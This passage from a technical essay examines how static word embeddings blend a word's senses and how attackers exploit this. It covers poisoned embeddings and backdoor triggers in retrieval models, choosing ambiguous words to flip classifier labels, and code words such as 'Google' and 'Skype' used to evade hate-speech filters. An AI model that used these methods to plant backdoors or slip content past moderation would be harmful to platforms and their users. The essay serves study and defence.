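Schuster and colleagues also tested whether an attacker who can overwrite existing text, as anyone can on Wikipedia, does better than one who can only add text. The two attackers got almost identical results on the pairs "war" and "peace", "freedom" and "slavery", and "ignorance" and "strength". Preventing people from editing existing pages would therefore not help much if they can still add new ones.

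Later attacks mostly target the model and its training data. The attack in *Humpty Dumpty* works only if the victim trains new vectors on a poisoned corpus, but many developers download a finished model instead. *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* (2021) describes an attack on such a model that changes a single row of its embedding table. The attacker picks a rare word as a trigger, uses training to find a vector that pushes any sentence containing it towards a chosen label, and writes that vector into the table before passing the model on. This replaces the word's weighted blend of senses directly, without poisoning a corpus. The tampering is hard to notice because the rest of the model is unchanged.

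*Apple of Sodom* (2022) applies the idea to models that produce one vector for a whole sentence. Its trigger is a meaningless string, such as "cf" in "I love the cf music", and classifiers built on the sentence vectors inherit the fault. *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) uses grammatical errors as triggers in search systems that match questions to passages by their vectors. The attacker needs only 0.048% of the searchable passages, but also poisons 5% to 50% of the training examples, and the larger shares are easy to detect. All three attacks depend on unusual strings or mistakes, whereas planting extra uses of "sick" would add only ordinary sentences that use the word in one of its real senses.

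## How a blended vector leads to a wrong label

An averaging classifier gives each word a fixed score, $w \cdot v$. This step is linear, so a blended vector produces a blended score. Take a word with two senses, and let $a$ be the weight of sense 1 in its vector. Write $s_1 = w \cdot v_1$ and $s_2 = w \cdot v_2$ for the scores the senses would get if each had its own vector. The word then scores

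$$w \cdot v \approx a\,s_1 + (1-a)\,s_2$$

in every sentence, whichever sense the writer means. In a sentence that uses sense 2 the score should be $s_2$, so the word is off by

$$a\,s_1 + (1-a)\,s_2 - s_2 = a\,(s_1 - s_2)$$

When a word is used in sense 1, its blended vector differs from the vector for that sense by $(1-a)(s_2 - s_1)$. If sense 1 makes up nine tenths of the blend ($a = 0.9$), the error is nine times as large when the word is used in sense 2.

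The two errors have opposite signs, and they cancel on average over text that uses the senses in the same proportions as the blend. A classifier can therefore look accurate on ordinary text. But if a writer always uses the word in sense 2, the classifier makes the larger error every time, in the same direction.

### How many words it takes

Suppose "sick" scores −2 when it means ill and +2 when it means excellent. If the blended vector weights these meanings 0.9 and 0.1, the word scores −1.6 in every sentence. That is 0.4 too high for a sick patient and 3.6 too low for a sick guitar solo.

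If "great" scores 2, "decent" scores 1, every other word scores 0 and $b$ is 0, the word scores in the ten-word review "Great band, great songs, great crowd, great lights, decent sound" add up to 9, and the classifier labels it positive. Each time "sick" replaces "great", the sum falls by 3.6.

| Replacements | Sum of word scores | Average | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 0.90 | positive |
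| 1 | 5.4 | 0.54 | positive |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.18 | positive |
| 3 | −1.8 | −0.18 | negative |

The altered review reads "Sick band, sick songs, sick crowd, great lights, decent sound", and anyone who knows the slang sees the same praise as before. In general, let $M$ be the sum of the word scores plus $nb$, $u$ the score of the replaced word, and $x$ the score of its replacement. The label flips once the number of replacements exceeds $M/(u-x)$, which here is 9/3.6, or 2.5.

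The number of replacements needed depends on the sense weights, which are approximate. Probing experiments by Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues suggested that a rare sense makes up a larger part of the vector than of the word's occurrences. If the excellent sense had a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.1, "sick" would score −0.8 and the writer would need four replacements. With equal weights, "sick" would score 0, and replacing every "great" in the review would still leave a sum of 1.

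### Which words an attacker can use

A useful word usually has its dominant sense on the wrong side of the classifier's boundary. If $s_1$ is negative and $s_2$ positive, the blended score is negative only when

$$a > \frac{s_2}{s_2 - s_1}$$

If a word's two senses score −2 and +2, the blend takes the sign of whichever sense has more than half the weight. If they score −1 and +3, the blend is negative only when the −1 sense has more than three quarters of the weight. A strongly negative sense can make the blend negative even when it isn't dominant. For example, a sense that scores −3 with a weight of 0.3 outweighs one that scores +1 with a weight of 0.7, so the word scores −0.2.

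The gap between $s_1$ and $s_2$ must also be large. "Bank" has two clearly different meanings, but a sentiment classifier will probably score both near zero, so blending them has almost no effect on its output. The same word could matter to a classifier that sorts pages into finance and geography. Whether a word is exploitable therefore depends on both the word and the labels.

Finally, readers have to understand the intended sense. This can conflict with the need for a dominant sense on the wrong side, because a meaning that is rare in the corpus may also be unfamiliar to many people. Both conditions can hold when the audience differs from the corpus, as when skateboarders read a comment and the word vectors come from news articles. They can also hold when the surrounding words make the meaning obvious, because a reader uses those words to interpret "sick", while an averaging classifier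 only adds up their scores. A sense that arose after the training corpus was collected has no weight in the vector, so the error is the whole gap, $s_1 - s_2$.

A blended score always lies between the scores of the two senses, so "sick" can never lower a review's score more than an unambiguous word for illness with a score of −2 would. "Awful" would lower it at least as much, but readers would then take the review for a complaint. Because "sick" has a second sense, readers still take the review as praise, so a negative label would be wrong.

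An attacker could use the word vectors themselves to find candidate words. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell from a noun's vector alone whether it belonged to one semantic category or several. The network was right for 81.2% of words, compared with 64.8% for a rule based on word frequency, and nearly always right for nouns with six or more categories. A cruder clue is the spread of a word's nearest neighbours. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, measured the average cosine distance among the 20 nearest neighbours in a word2vec space built from cooking recipes. It was 0.28 for homonyms, 0.24 for words with related senses and 0.21 for words with a single sense. In a corpus of children's stories, the figures were closer together, at 0.32, 0.30 and 0.28. Neither method would show whether a word's senses fall on opposite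 sides of a classifier's boundary, so the attacker would still have to query the classifier for each word's score and compare it with the intended meaning.

### Missed content and false alarms

In a filter that looks for harmful text, the blend causes two different errors. One is missed content, which occurs when a writer uses a usually harmless word with a harmful meaning. Suppose scores above zero indicate harm, and the word's harmless sense scores 0 while its harmful sense scores 4. If their weights in the blend are 0.95 and 0.05, the word scores only 0.2, and nearly all the evidence of harm is lost. The filter then lets the message through to the people who understand it. Groups that use ordinary words as code rely on such gaps.

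A false alarm is the reverse, a harmless use of a word that the filter associates with harm. If "shoot" scores 3 as an act of violence and 0 in photography, with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, its blended score is 2.1, so "We shoot the bride at noon" looks like a threat. This hurts the photographer and normally benefits nobody. The "sick" review is also a false alarm if the classifier's job is to find complaints. Someone could still exploit false alarms, for example by posting reviews that read as enthusiastic but lower a product's automatically computed rating, or by flooding moderators with harmless posts. These motives are conjecture, whereas the motive for hiding harmful content is clear.

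The operator can't fix both errors by moving the threshold. A lower threshold catches more coded messages but also flags more photographers, and a higher one does the opposite. Retraining the weights can't fix both errors either, because the word still has one score for both uses.

Some false alarms that look like sense errors have another cause. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives "He called me an idiot, but he was just joking" as a sentence in which a fixed vector misleads. "Idiot" has its usual meaning there, and the rest of the sentence shows that the insult was a joke, so a separate vector for each dictionary sense would not help. The paper also lists spellings that different languages share, such as "Gift", which is German for poison. This case does blend senses, because a lowercased embedding table trained on a mixture of English and German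 would have a single vector for both meanings.

### When the effect shrinks

The derivation assumes that the word vectors come from a general corpus and stay fixed. A fastText classifier instead learns its vectors from the labelled texts, so a word's effect depends on how often it appears under each label. Naive Bayes, a simple method based on word counts, illustrates this. When both labels have equal amounts of text, it scores a word by the logarithm of the ratio of its count in positive texts to its count in negative texts.

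For example, let "sick" mean ill in 40 negative and 10 positive reviews, and excellent in 9 positive and 1 negative. Scored separately, the "ill" sense would get −1.39 and the "excellent" sense 2.20. The pooled word gets $\ln(19/41)$, or −0.77. The blend formula with weights of 50/60 and 10/60 gives −0.79, which happens to be close in this case, but the weights now come from the labelled reviews. In a collection of skateboarding reviews, where nearly every "sick" is praise, the word's score would be positive. The slang would then be scored correctly, but "the singer was sick" would count as praise.

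Training only the weights $w$ on top of frozen vectors gives less protection. With 300-dimensional vectors, the classifier has 301 numbers to adjust for the whole vocabulary, so it can't correct the score of "sick" without changing the scores of other words.

A single ambiguous word is harmless in most long texts because it contributes so little to the average, but averaging also shrinks the contribution of each word that provides real evidence. If a thousand-word review were as enthusiastic per word as the ten-word one, its sum would be 900 and the attacker would need to replace 251 words, about a quarter of the text. Few real reviews contain that much praise. If most of the thousand words are neutral and the sum is only 50, replacing 14 words is enough.

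Other words can also outweigh the error. In the example, "great lights" and "decent sound" add 3 to the sum and keep the review positive after two replacements. People who write "sick" as praise probably use other favourable words nearby. This would reduce accidental errors more than deliberate ones, because an attacker can also choose the surrounding words.

### Experiments on ambiguity

The best evidence about blending in an averaging classifier comes from Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues, who also tested their ordinary vectors and the two kinds of sense-vector sums on four standard datasets. They trained classifiers on the average of each sentence's word vectors and varied only the vectors.

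| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary vectors | Weighted by frequency | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 71.4 | 72.0 | 68.8 |
| Subjective or objective sentences | 89.2 | 89.4 | 87.9 |
| Paraphrase detection | 71.3 | 71.5 | 71.3 |

Frequency weights also beat equal weights on the remaining dataset, product reviews, by 72.3% to 69.1%. Equal weights had done best when the task was to recover every sense of a word. In ordinary sentences, however, words usually have their dominant sense, so giving a rare sense more influence mostly adds noise. For example, in a related task, labelling names and phrases by type, the classifier with equal weights labelled "Friday" a place in a sentence about an office that "announced Friday", because Friday is also the name of a mountain.

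These results measure accuracy on text where each sense occurs about as often as usual, and where the formula predicts that errors largely cancel. They neither confirm nor refute the argument about attacks, because an attacker chooses the sense that the vector represents worst. In the same study, a classifier's ability to recognise a sense from an ordinary word vector fell sharply once the sense made up less than about 30% of the word's uses. The film-review comparison is also a weak test of sentiment, because the marked senses belong to nouns linked in Wikipedia, while reviews express much of their opinion through adjectives.

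A more direct objection is that blending seems to do little damage to sentiment classification. Li and Jurafsky (2015), in *Do Multi-Sense Embeddings Improve Natural Language Understanding?*, trained several vectors per word and represented each occurrence by the average of those vectors, weighted by how probable each sense was in that context. This replaces the constant $a$ in the formula with a weight that depends on the sentence, which should have raised accuracy if blending did much damage. On film reviews, accuracy was 75.0% with both the sense vectors and ordinary ones. Joining the two doubled the length and gave 76.3%, while an ordinary vector of that length gave 76.8%. Results on a second sentiment dataset were just as close. Separate senses did help on some other tasks, such as naming the relation between two nouns, where accuracy rose from 74.8% to 76.2%.

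Li and Jurafsky suggest that sentiment depends on a few words like "good" and "bad", whose senses tend to have similar sentiment, which makes the gap $s_1 - s_2$ small. They give "sound" as an exception, since it is praise in "safe and sound" and neutral in "movie sound", but they suspect that such cases are uncommon. This is a good reason to expect few accidental errors, but an attacker needs only a handful of unusual words to cause errors deliberately. Their sentiment models also combined words with recurrent and recursive networks, which can use context to some extent, so an averaging classifier might have gained more from separate senses.

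By contrast, Pilehvar, Camacho-Collados and colleagues (2017), in *Towards a Seamless Integration of Word Senses into Downstream NLP Applications*, found that working out the sense of each word before passing the text to a classifier consistently improved results on several topic and sentiment datasets. The gains were clearest with broad sense categories and long documents. Long documents give the software more context for working out each sense, which may explain the gains there even though each ambiguous word is diluted by more of the surrounding text.

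None of these experiments increases a word's ambiguity while holding everything else constant. Regneri and colleagues came closer by merging pairs of words with very different meanings into pseudowords, so that "structure" and "marmelade" (their spelling) became "structalade". To keep either meaning from dominating, they paired only words whose frequencies differed by at most a factor of ten. They merged up to 50 pairs in each of two corpora, recipes and children's stories, and trained a small GPT-2 model from scratch on each version.

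The models' overall accuracy at predicting the next word went up, apparently because the vocabulary had shrunk relative to the length of the text, but their accuracy went down on passages that contained the ambiguous words or their synonyms. This result may not carry over to classifiers built on static embeddings, because GPT-2 uses context, the task was not classification, and nobody was trying to mislead the model.

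No published experiment appears to vary only a word's ambiguity in a static classifier and then count the wrong labels. The error formula is therefore derived from the averaging rule and the approximate blend of Arora and colleagues, and the "sick" figures only illustrate it. A small experiment could test the formula by merging a favourable and an unfavourable word into one token in varying proportions, retraining the vectors and the classifier, and testing on sentences that use the rarer meaning. The formula predicts the token's score at each proportion and the proportion at which the score changes sign.

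### Does the length of the vectors matter?

A different explanation for the weakness of text classifiers is the number of dimensions in the word vectors. In *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers*, Chattopadhyay, Goswami and Chattopadhyay (2024) trained ten LSTMs, recurrent networks that read words in order, on word2vec vectors of 100 to 1,100 dimensions. The attack deleted each word in turn to find which words most affected the classification, then replaced those with close synonyms until the label changed. The researchers built a set of altered texts against each classifier and tested every set on all ten.

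On IMDB film reviews, the classifiers were right 91% to 95% of the time before the attack. Accuracy fell to between 22% and 33% on texts altered to fool the classifier being tested, but only to between 68% and 86% on texts altered to fool a classifier with a different number of dimensions. The gap was smaller on tweets, where accuracy was 56% to 67% on the first kind of text and 65% to 75% on the second. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that an attack works well only when the dimensions match, and propose letting classifiers of different dimensions vote on the label.

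The experiment lacks the control needed to support this conclusion. Whenever the dimensions matched, the classifier was also the one the attack had queried. A second classifier with the same number of dimensions, trained from a different random start, might have resisted the altered texts just as well as one with a different number, because the attack stops as soon as the queried classifier changes its label, which leaves the text just past that classifier's boundary. If so, voting among independently trained classifiers could help whatever their dimensions.

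On the film reviews, the classifiers' accuracy on their own attack texts did not change steadily with vector length. It was 26% at 100 dimensions, 22% at 1,000 and 28% at 1,100, which suggests that adding dimensions did not in itself make a classifier more or less vulnerable. On the tweets, accuracy rose fairly steadily from 56.4% at 100 dimensions to 67.0% at 1,050, so longer vectors may have offered some protection there.

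An averaging classifier reduces each word's vector to one score, so the number of dimensions does not appear in the error formula. It can still affect the error indirectly by changing how well training separates words and senses. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues used a linear classifier to predict semantic categories from skip-gram vectors, its F1 score rose from 0.723 at 100 dimensions to 0.747 at 400. The longer vectors held slightly more usable information about the senses, but an averaging classifier would still have to reduce that information to one score per word.

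### Changing a single word

Early work suggested that changing one word was rarely enough to mislead a classifier. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) used a classifier's gradients to find the most damaging swap and accepted only replacements likely to preserve the meaning. They found some cases in sentiment classification where one swap was enough, but called them "not abundant".

Later results look far worse for the classifier. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) tested every word in a vocabulary of about 30,000 by putting it in place of each word in turn in correctly classified news articles and film reviews. They then measured the share of texts whose label changed for at least one replacement. For a BERT classifier, 95% of the words could each flip the labels of at least 6.5% of the news articles and 12.4% of the reviews. The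 most effective 0.1% of words could flip 38.7% of the articles and 49.4% of the reviews.

These counts include altered texts whether or not they still make sense, so they are not directly comparable with the HotFlip result. Xu and colleagues therefore also built an attack that used only the 50 most effective words and kept only candidates that passed a similarity check. It succeeded on 82.7% of the news articles and 93.5% of the reviews, and human raters thought the original label still applied to 87% of the altered articles and 93% of the altered reviews. The classifiers in these tests processed words in context, and the researchers did not study senses. They found that inserting "online" into business articles repeatedly changed the predicted label to technology. An association between "online" and the technology label explains this without any second meaning.

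In an averaging classifier, the same measurement needs no search, because the best replacement always removes the word with the highest score, $u_{\max}$. A new word with score $x$ then flips a positive text when $M < u_{\max} - x$. The words with the most extreme scores therefore flip the most texts, and an unambiguous insult flips more than any word with a blended vector. Once readers have to agree that the meaning is unchanged, most of those words are ruled out and ambiguous ones become useful. Replacing "great" with "sick" in "The gig was great" lowers the sum from 2 to −1.6, which flips the label.

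## Ordinary words used with a hidden meaning

Many people who want to get past moderation filters use code words, which are ordinary words that a group uses with a hidden meaning. The hidden meaning has little or no weight in the word's vector, but readers who know the code understand it. This is the best-documented real use of ambiguity against text classifiers, although the evidence consists mostly of word counts and results from detectors that researchers built themselves. Little is known about how the platforms' own filters scored posts containing code words.

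### Operation Google

In September 2016 Google announced machine-learning tools against online harassment, developed by its subsidiary Jigsaw. On 22 September a thread on /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan, called on users to sabotage the tools by replacing racial slurs with the names of technology companies, using "Google" for Black people and "Skype" for Jews. *Racist Social Media Users Have A New Code To Avoid Censorship*, Kantrowitz's BuzzFeed News report of 1 October, described the aim as getting Google to filter out its own name.

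This was a plan to poison training data. The Daily Dot, a news site, pointed out that the organisers did not at first want the code to be secret, because Google's software had to learn to link each brand name with the slur it replaced. Many people then used the words in earnest to post abuse that a platform might otherwise remove. If the poisoning works, the classifier learns the hidden sense and wrongly flags people who merely mention the company, whereas evasion works only if the classifier does not learn that sense and so misses the abuse.

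*Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016), a measurement study of the board, shows how quickly the new sense appeared. On the day of the thread, "Google" occurred on /pol/ at over five times its normal rate and "Skype" at almost twice. By 26 September, use of both words had fallen, though they remained somewhat more common than before the thread. The slurs that the two words were meant to replace did not become noticeably rarer.

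The effect on Twitter was much smaller. In a 1% sample of public tweets, the researchers searched for five hashtags connected with the operation. Use of the hashtags peaked on 23 September, when the most popular one appeared in 5 of about 3 million tweets, a rate the researchers found hard to reconcile with the press attention. *Code* (2016), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, nonetheless described examples on Twitter as easy to find. Both can be true, because a search finds even very rare posts, and a hashtag count misses tweets that use a brand name as a plain word. Still, at anything like that rate, the hidden sense would make up a tiny share of all uses of "Google" on Twitter and would barely affect a vector trained on tweets. The organisers were far more likely to evade a filter built on such vectors than to poison it.

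### What the surrounding words give away

Even when a code word hides one word of a message, the rest of the message may reveal its meaning. Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, measured how much it reveals. They collected over a million tweets from 23 September to 18 October 2016 that contained any of six known code words, and kept about 250,000 distinct English tweets. They labelled randomly chosen tweets until they had a roughly balanced set of 1,048 hateful and 951 non-hateful tweets. Every tweet contained a code word, so the presence of one could not separate the two groups. One harmless example was "I skype my mom everyday".

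Software first removed punctuation and very frequent or very rare words from each tweet, then turned each remaining word into its dictionary form. The classifier reduced the tweet to a bag of words, a list of which of these words it contained, ignoring their order. A support vector machine then learned one weight per word, choosing the weights to leave as wide a gap as possible between hateful and harmless tweets. To classify a tweet, it adds up the weights of the tweet's words and compares the sum with a threshold. An averaging classifier works almost the same way, except that here the weights are learned directly from the labelled tweets and the sum is not divided by the length of the text.

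In ten-fold cross-validation, this classifier labeled 79.4% of the tweets correctly. Labeling every tweet hateful would have given 52.4% accuracy. The classifier caught 873 of the 1,048 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 236 of the 951 others.

The success came from words such as "white", "war", "destroy" and "gas", from campaign slogans and alt-right hashtags, and from triple parentheses, which antisemites on Twitter put around the names of Jews. "Gas" almost always occurred in a call to murder. Each clue was weak by itself. The strongest, a campaign hashtag, had a correlation of only 0.149 with the hateful label, where 1 is a perfect match. Even a linear rule that ignores word order can therefore correctly classify text containing a code word when enough of the surrounding words are associated with the same label.

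However, a writer can remove most of these clues. The slogans reveal more about the writer's politics than about the meaning of "skype", and leaving them out doesn't change the message. The code word adds the same amount to the sum in every tweet, so a hateful tweet whose other words are neutral would score about the same as one about a phone call. Many writers made detection easier by using several code words at once. "Google" and "Skype" appeared together in 9.6% of the hateful tweets. A person would notice two company names side by side in the plural, but a linear rule can only add the words' separate contributions.

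The labels also do not quite match word senses. Magu and colleagues marked a tweet as hateful only if it seemed to target a community. A tweet warning a racist user that everybody now knew what the code words meant counted as harmless, although it used them in the hidden sense. Some of the classifier's errors may come from such tweets, which use the same words as the abuse they condemn.

The classifier's performance would also look worse outside a balanced test set. Suppose that one in a hundred tweets containing "skype" uses the word as code. If the classifier kept the same error rates, only about 3% of the tweets it flagged would be hateful, because it flags a quarter of the harmless ones. When Magu and colleagues applied the classifier to 23,401 further tweets to find abusive accounts, they partly allowed for this by listing only accounts with at least about four flagged tweets. That protects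 someone who mentions Skype occasionally better than someone who mentions it constantly, since 20 harmless tweets would produce about five false flags on average.

### One spelling in two collections of text

Magu and colleagues started from a known list of code words. Taylor, Peignon and Chen (2017), in *Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media*, wanted to find unlisted ones. They describe code words as a problem of "word polysemy" that is especially hard because no public dictionary contains the hidden meanings. *Silent Signals, Loud Impact* (2024) takes a similar view of dog whistles, phrases that sound innocent to the general public but carry a second message for insiders. It treats them as a case of word sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which sense a word has in a given text.

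Taylor and colleagues trained separate word vectors on ordinary and extremist text and compared them. The ordinary text was about 10 million tweets from Twitter's free sample, excluding any with a known hate term. The extremist text came from two white supremacist websites and from 20,000 Twitter accounts chosen at random from the network around 18 of the sites' authors. The paper reports over 36 million tweets from these accounts in one place and around 400,000 in another, which makes it hard to judge how reliable the extremist vectors are.

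They also used two definitions of a word's context. The usual one, which they call topical, is the window of neighbouring words. It places words close together if they occur in the same discussions. The other, called functional, consists of the words grammatically linked to it, such as the verb it is the object of. This places words close together if they play the same part in sentences. "Florida", for instance, ends up near "Texas" and "California", because people say the same kinds of things about states.

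In the vectors from ordinary text, the four nearest topical neighbours of "skypes" included "facetime" and "phone", and the grammatical ones included "whatsapp" and "snapchat", as expected. In the vectors from extremist text, three of the four topical neighbours were still related to online services, but the fourth was an antisemitic slur. The only service among the grammatical neighbours was "facebook", and the others were "animals", "cockroaches" and a dated term for Black people.

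Grammatical context works better here than topical context because a code word takes the grammatical role of the word it replaces. In a sentence demanding that "skypes" be deported, the name of a messaging app is the object of "deport", which is normally a group of people. The topics around the word change less, partly because writers who use one brand name as code often use others in the same sentence, so the word still appears near company names.

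The comparison is flawed, though, because the two sets of vectors came from different models. The topical vectors came from fastText, which also uses the letter strings within words, and the grammatical ones from a version of word2vec that uses dependencies between words instead of a window. "Skyped" and "skype-ing" were both among the topical neighbours in ordinary text, and their spelling alone would bring them close to "skypes". Some of the difference between the two lists may come from spelling rather than the type of context. The published example also covers only one word, with four neighbours per list.

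To search for new code words, Taylor and colleagues started with known hate terms and collected their neighbours in the extremist vectors, then the neighbours of those. They ranked the results with PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages, so that words close to many hate terms ranked highest. They then removed the known terms and kept only words that occurred in a larger share of extremist documents than of ordinary ones. They counted a remaining word as a strong candidate if at least one of its five nearest neighbours, topical or grammatical, was a known hate term. This left 55 strong candidates and 262 weaker ones. The researchers call these suggestions, and a person still has to decide whether each word has a hidden sense.

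The method depends on the same blending of senses into one vector that makes code words effective. The hidden sense accounts for a larger share of a word's uses in the extremist text, so it has more weight in the vector and changes the word's nearest neighbours. In the ordinary text its weight is close to zero. A platform-wide filter that uses the ordinary vectors would therefore treat "skypes" as another word for messaging, while a filter that uses the extremist vectors would treat harmless mentions of Skype calls as suspicious.

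### Whether readers can tell

Evasion is useful only if people understand the message, so Taylor and colleagues also tested whether they do. They picked eight words, mostly from their candidates, and added a slur and the word "water" as checks. For each word, they drew five tweets or article titles at random from each of three sources: the extremist collection, the ordinary sample, and tweets gathered by searching for hate keywords. About 50 people rated each set on a five-point scale from very unlikely to very likely to be hate speech. Apart from those for the slur, the texts contained no known hate terms, and nobody told the raters what the other words meant.

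Agreement between raters was 0.871 for the extremist texts, 0.807 for the keyword texts and 0.676 for the ordinary sample, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The paper's abstract gives the 0.676 figure for the keyword texts, but the detailed results give it for the ordinary sample. Raters agreed most on the extremist texts, where the rest of the sentence tends to make the hostility clear. One example blamed "googles" for an attack on a police officer, so the word clearly did not refer to the search engine.

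Raters can agree and still be wrong, so Taylor and colleagues also compared the majority's rating for each word with their own labels. On hate speech, the raters' F1 score was 0.93 for the extremist texts, 0.86 for the ordinary ones and 0.75 for the keyword ones. Each score covers only ten words, including the two easy checks, so a different rating for one word would change it a lot. Several of the other eight words were dehumanising insults whose meaning is hardly hidden. The experiment supports the claim that people can often spot abuse without knowing the code. It did not test whether adding the discovered words to a classifier improves it.

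### Coded posts in 2025 and 2026

More recent work covers a much wider range of disguises. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,400 TikTok captions from spring 2026 and 600 posts from the preceding autumn and winter on Bluesky, a Twitter-like network. Some contained terms that earlier studies associated with coded language, and the rest were a random sample. Two annotators marked 44.8% of the posts as containing at least one disguised expression, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.85.

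Firoozfar and colleagues then compared several ways of telling coded posts from ordinary ones.

| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Always answering "not coded" (calculated) | 55.2 |
| word2vec similarity to known coded terms | 51.5 |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) with a linear classifier | 68.1 |
| Letter sequences with a linear classifier | 68.4 |
| Three language models, without a list of disguises | 78.5 to 82.2 |
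| The same models with the researchers' list | 82.8 to 84.3 |

TF-IDF counts the words in a text and gives more weight to those that occur in few other texts. The three language models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4, each received written instructions and four worked examples. GPT-5.4 with the full list of disguises had the best result, 84.3%.

The word2vec method did worse than a program that never flags anything. It flagged 69% of the coded posts but correctly left only 37% of the ordinary ones unflagged, so it flagged about two thirds of all posts. This is probably because many ordinary posts contained the listed terms in their normal sense, which a static vector cannot distinguish from the coded one, or other words on the same subjects. This would be an example of the blending problem in real posts, although the result also depends on the seed terms and the cut-off. Unlike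 the word-count classifier, the method also had no labelled examples to learn from.

Firoozfar and colleagues' test of the word-count classifiers is also relevant to new code words. They kept all posts found with the same search term in either the training set or the test set, so the classifiers could not succeed by memorising a term. The classifiers reached 68% accuracy on disguises that were largely new to them. Magu and colleagues' 79% came from a test in which the same six code words appeared in training and testing. The two datasets differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but one would expect a lower score on unseen terms.

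The researchers sort disguises into 11 types by how a writer hides the meaning and a reader recovers it. Most types involve changing the spelling, sound or language of a word, or replacing it with an emoji. Code words mainly belong to a type called conventional sign reassignment, in which a community agrees on a new meaning for an unchanged word or symbol. For example, people on TikTok write "accountant" for sex worker. No rule connects the two meanings, so a reader has to know the convention or work it out from the context. Metaphors that reuse an ordinary word are a separate type, but they cause the same problem for a static vector.

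Reassigned words were the hardest type for GPT-5.4. Without the list, the model recognised 72 of the 128 posts containing one as coded (56%). With the list, it recognised 91 (71%), the lowest rate among the 11 types. When it had to point to the exact expression, it found 40% of reassigned words without the list and 57% with it. It recognised 94% of the posts with altered spellings when it had the list. Altered spellings are easier to spot because the word itself looks strange, while a reassigned word such as "accountant" looks normal until the sentence around it stops making sense.

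The improvement from the list may be somewhat inflated, because the annotators sorted the posts using the same categories that the prompt described to the model. GPT-5.4 also wrongly flagged more ordinary posts with the list (10%) than without it (about 7%). Firoozfar and colleagues don't break down the word2vec and word-count results by type, so it's unclear how much of those methods' failure comes from reassigned words.

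A language model that reads the whole post can use the surrounding words, but this was not a controlled test of the effect of context. Many of the codes may also have appeared in the models' training text. On a separate set of 800 Chinese Google Maps reviews, about half of which contained coded language, GPT-5.4 detected only 17% of the coded reviews without the list and 42% with it. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, detected 79% with the list.

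A post that contains a code word does not necessarily break any rule. People also use code words to discuss sensitive subjects that platforms suppress, and Firoozfar and colleagues warn against removing posts automatically just for containing one.

### How much readers lose

A code word that only the group understands hides the message from the public as well as from the filter. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) tried to measure both effects in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*. Algospeak is language that writers alter so that people still understand it but automatic moderation does not. The further a writer moves from plain wording, the more messages should get past the filter and the fewer readers should understand them.

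The researchers wrote 20 short sentences of COVID-19 misinformation that GPT-4o reliably recognised as false. GPT-4o also listed the six words in each sentence that mattered most to its verdict. A researcher then replaced one to five of these words, starting with the most important, using seven methods, including code words. This produced 700 altered sentences. Seven language models judged whether each sentence was misinformation and, in a separate task, tried to restore the original words, as a proxy for human understanding.

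To summarise the results, Fillies and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves. If $d$ is the number of replaced words, the share of readers who still understand is approximately

$$U(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\alpha(d - \beta)}}$$

where $\beta$ is the number of replacements at which understanding falls to one half and $\alpha$ sets how steeply it falls. A similar curve describes detection. The table gives the halfway points for GPT-4o-mini. The experiment stopped at five replacements, so anything above that is an extrapolation.

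| Type of change | Half the sentences escape detection | Half the meaning is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Code words | 2.7 | 0.85 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.76 |
| Abbreviations | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Spelling by sound | over 5 | over 5 |

Code words were the quickest way past the detector, but the models lost the meaning even sooner. GPT-4o-mini recovered a single code word in only 40% of cases, and the fitted curve suggests that fewer than one in ten sentences with a single code word escaped detection. If the two outcomes were independent, only about 3% of such sentences would both escape and be understood. The other six models gave similar results, with half the sentences escaping after 1.7 to 2.7 code words and half the meaning lost after 0.5 to 1.2. An appendix puts the detection figure for GPT-4o-mini at 3.7 instead of 2.7, a difference the paper does not explain, but both figures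 are well above the point at which understanding fails.

The order of the two thresholds makes the detection results harder to interpret. If readers can no longer tell what a sentence claims, it is not a valid adversarial example, and a detector that stops labeling it misinformation hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Some of the sentences with three or more code words were probably nonsense that would not have misled any reader.

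The bigger limitation is that the study used language models instead of human readers, and the models had no experience of the code. A researcher had invented the replacement words, and the model received each sentence without any conversation around it. Members of a group learn its vocabulary through repeated use. As Fillies and colleagues acknowledge, a shared background makes $\beta$ larger in the formula, and understanding would barely fall for a group that knows the code well. Their figures therefore apply to somebody who wants strangers to understand a new code word immediately. They apply less to the users of /pol/, who had read the thread that explained the code. The exact thresholds may also change with other material, because the study used only 20 original sentences on one subject.

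The experiment points to a difficulty for anyone who wants a large audience. Strangers can learn a code only if somebody explains it or enough examples circulate for them to work it out, and moderators can read the same explanations. In 2016 the organisers announced theirs on a public board, and a news report covered it nine days later. A code helps a writer most after the audience has learned the new sense but before the filter's training data contains it.

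### Senses that are newer than the vectors

The error is largest when the hidden sense is newer than the training corpus and so has no weight in the vector. Replacing the linear rule with a more elaborate classifier would not make the word easier to interpret, because every classifier on top of the table receives the same vector. Any clue to the new sense has to come from the other words in the text.

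New senses are harder to detect than new spellings. If a group invents a word, a word2vec table has no row for it, so the software can at least flag it as unknown. If the group gives an old word a new sense, the lookup returns a vector based on thousands of ordinary uses, and nothing in the table shows that the vector is out of date. fastText also gives vectors to unknown words, so new spellings can go unnoticed too. If "skypes" had been missing from its training text, fastText would have placed it near "skype", which is reasonable given the spelling but wrong about the meaning.

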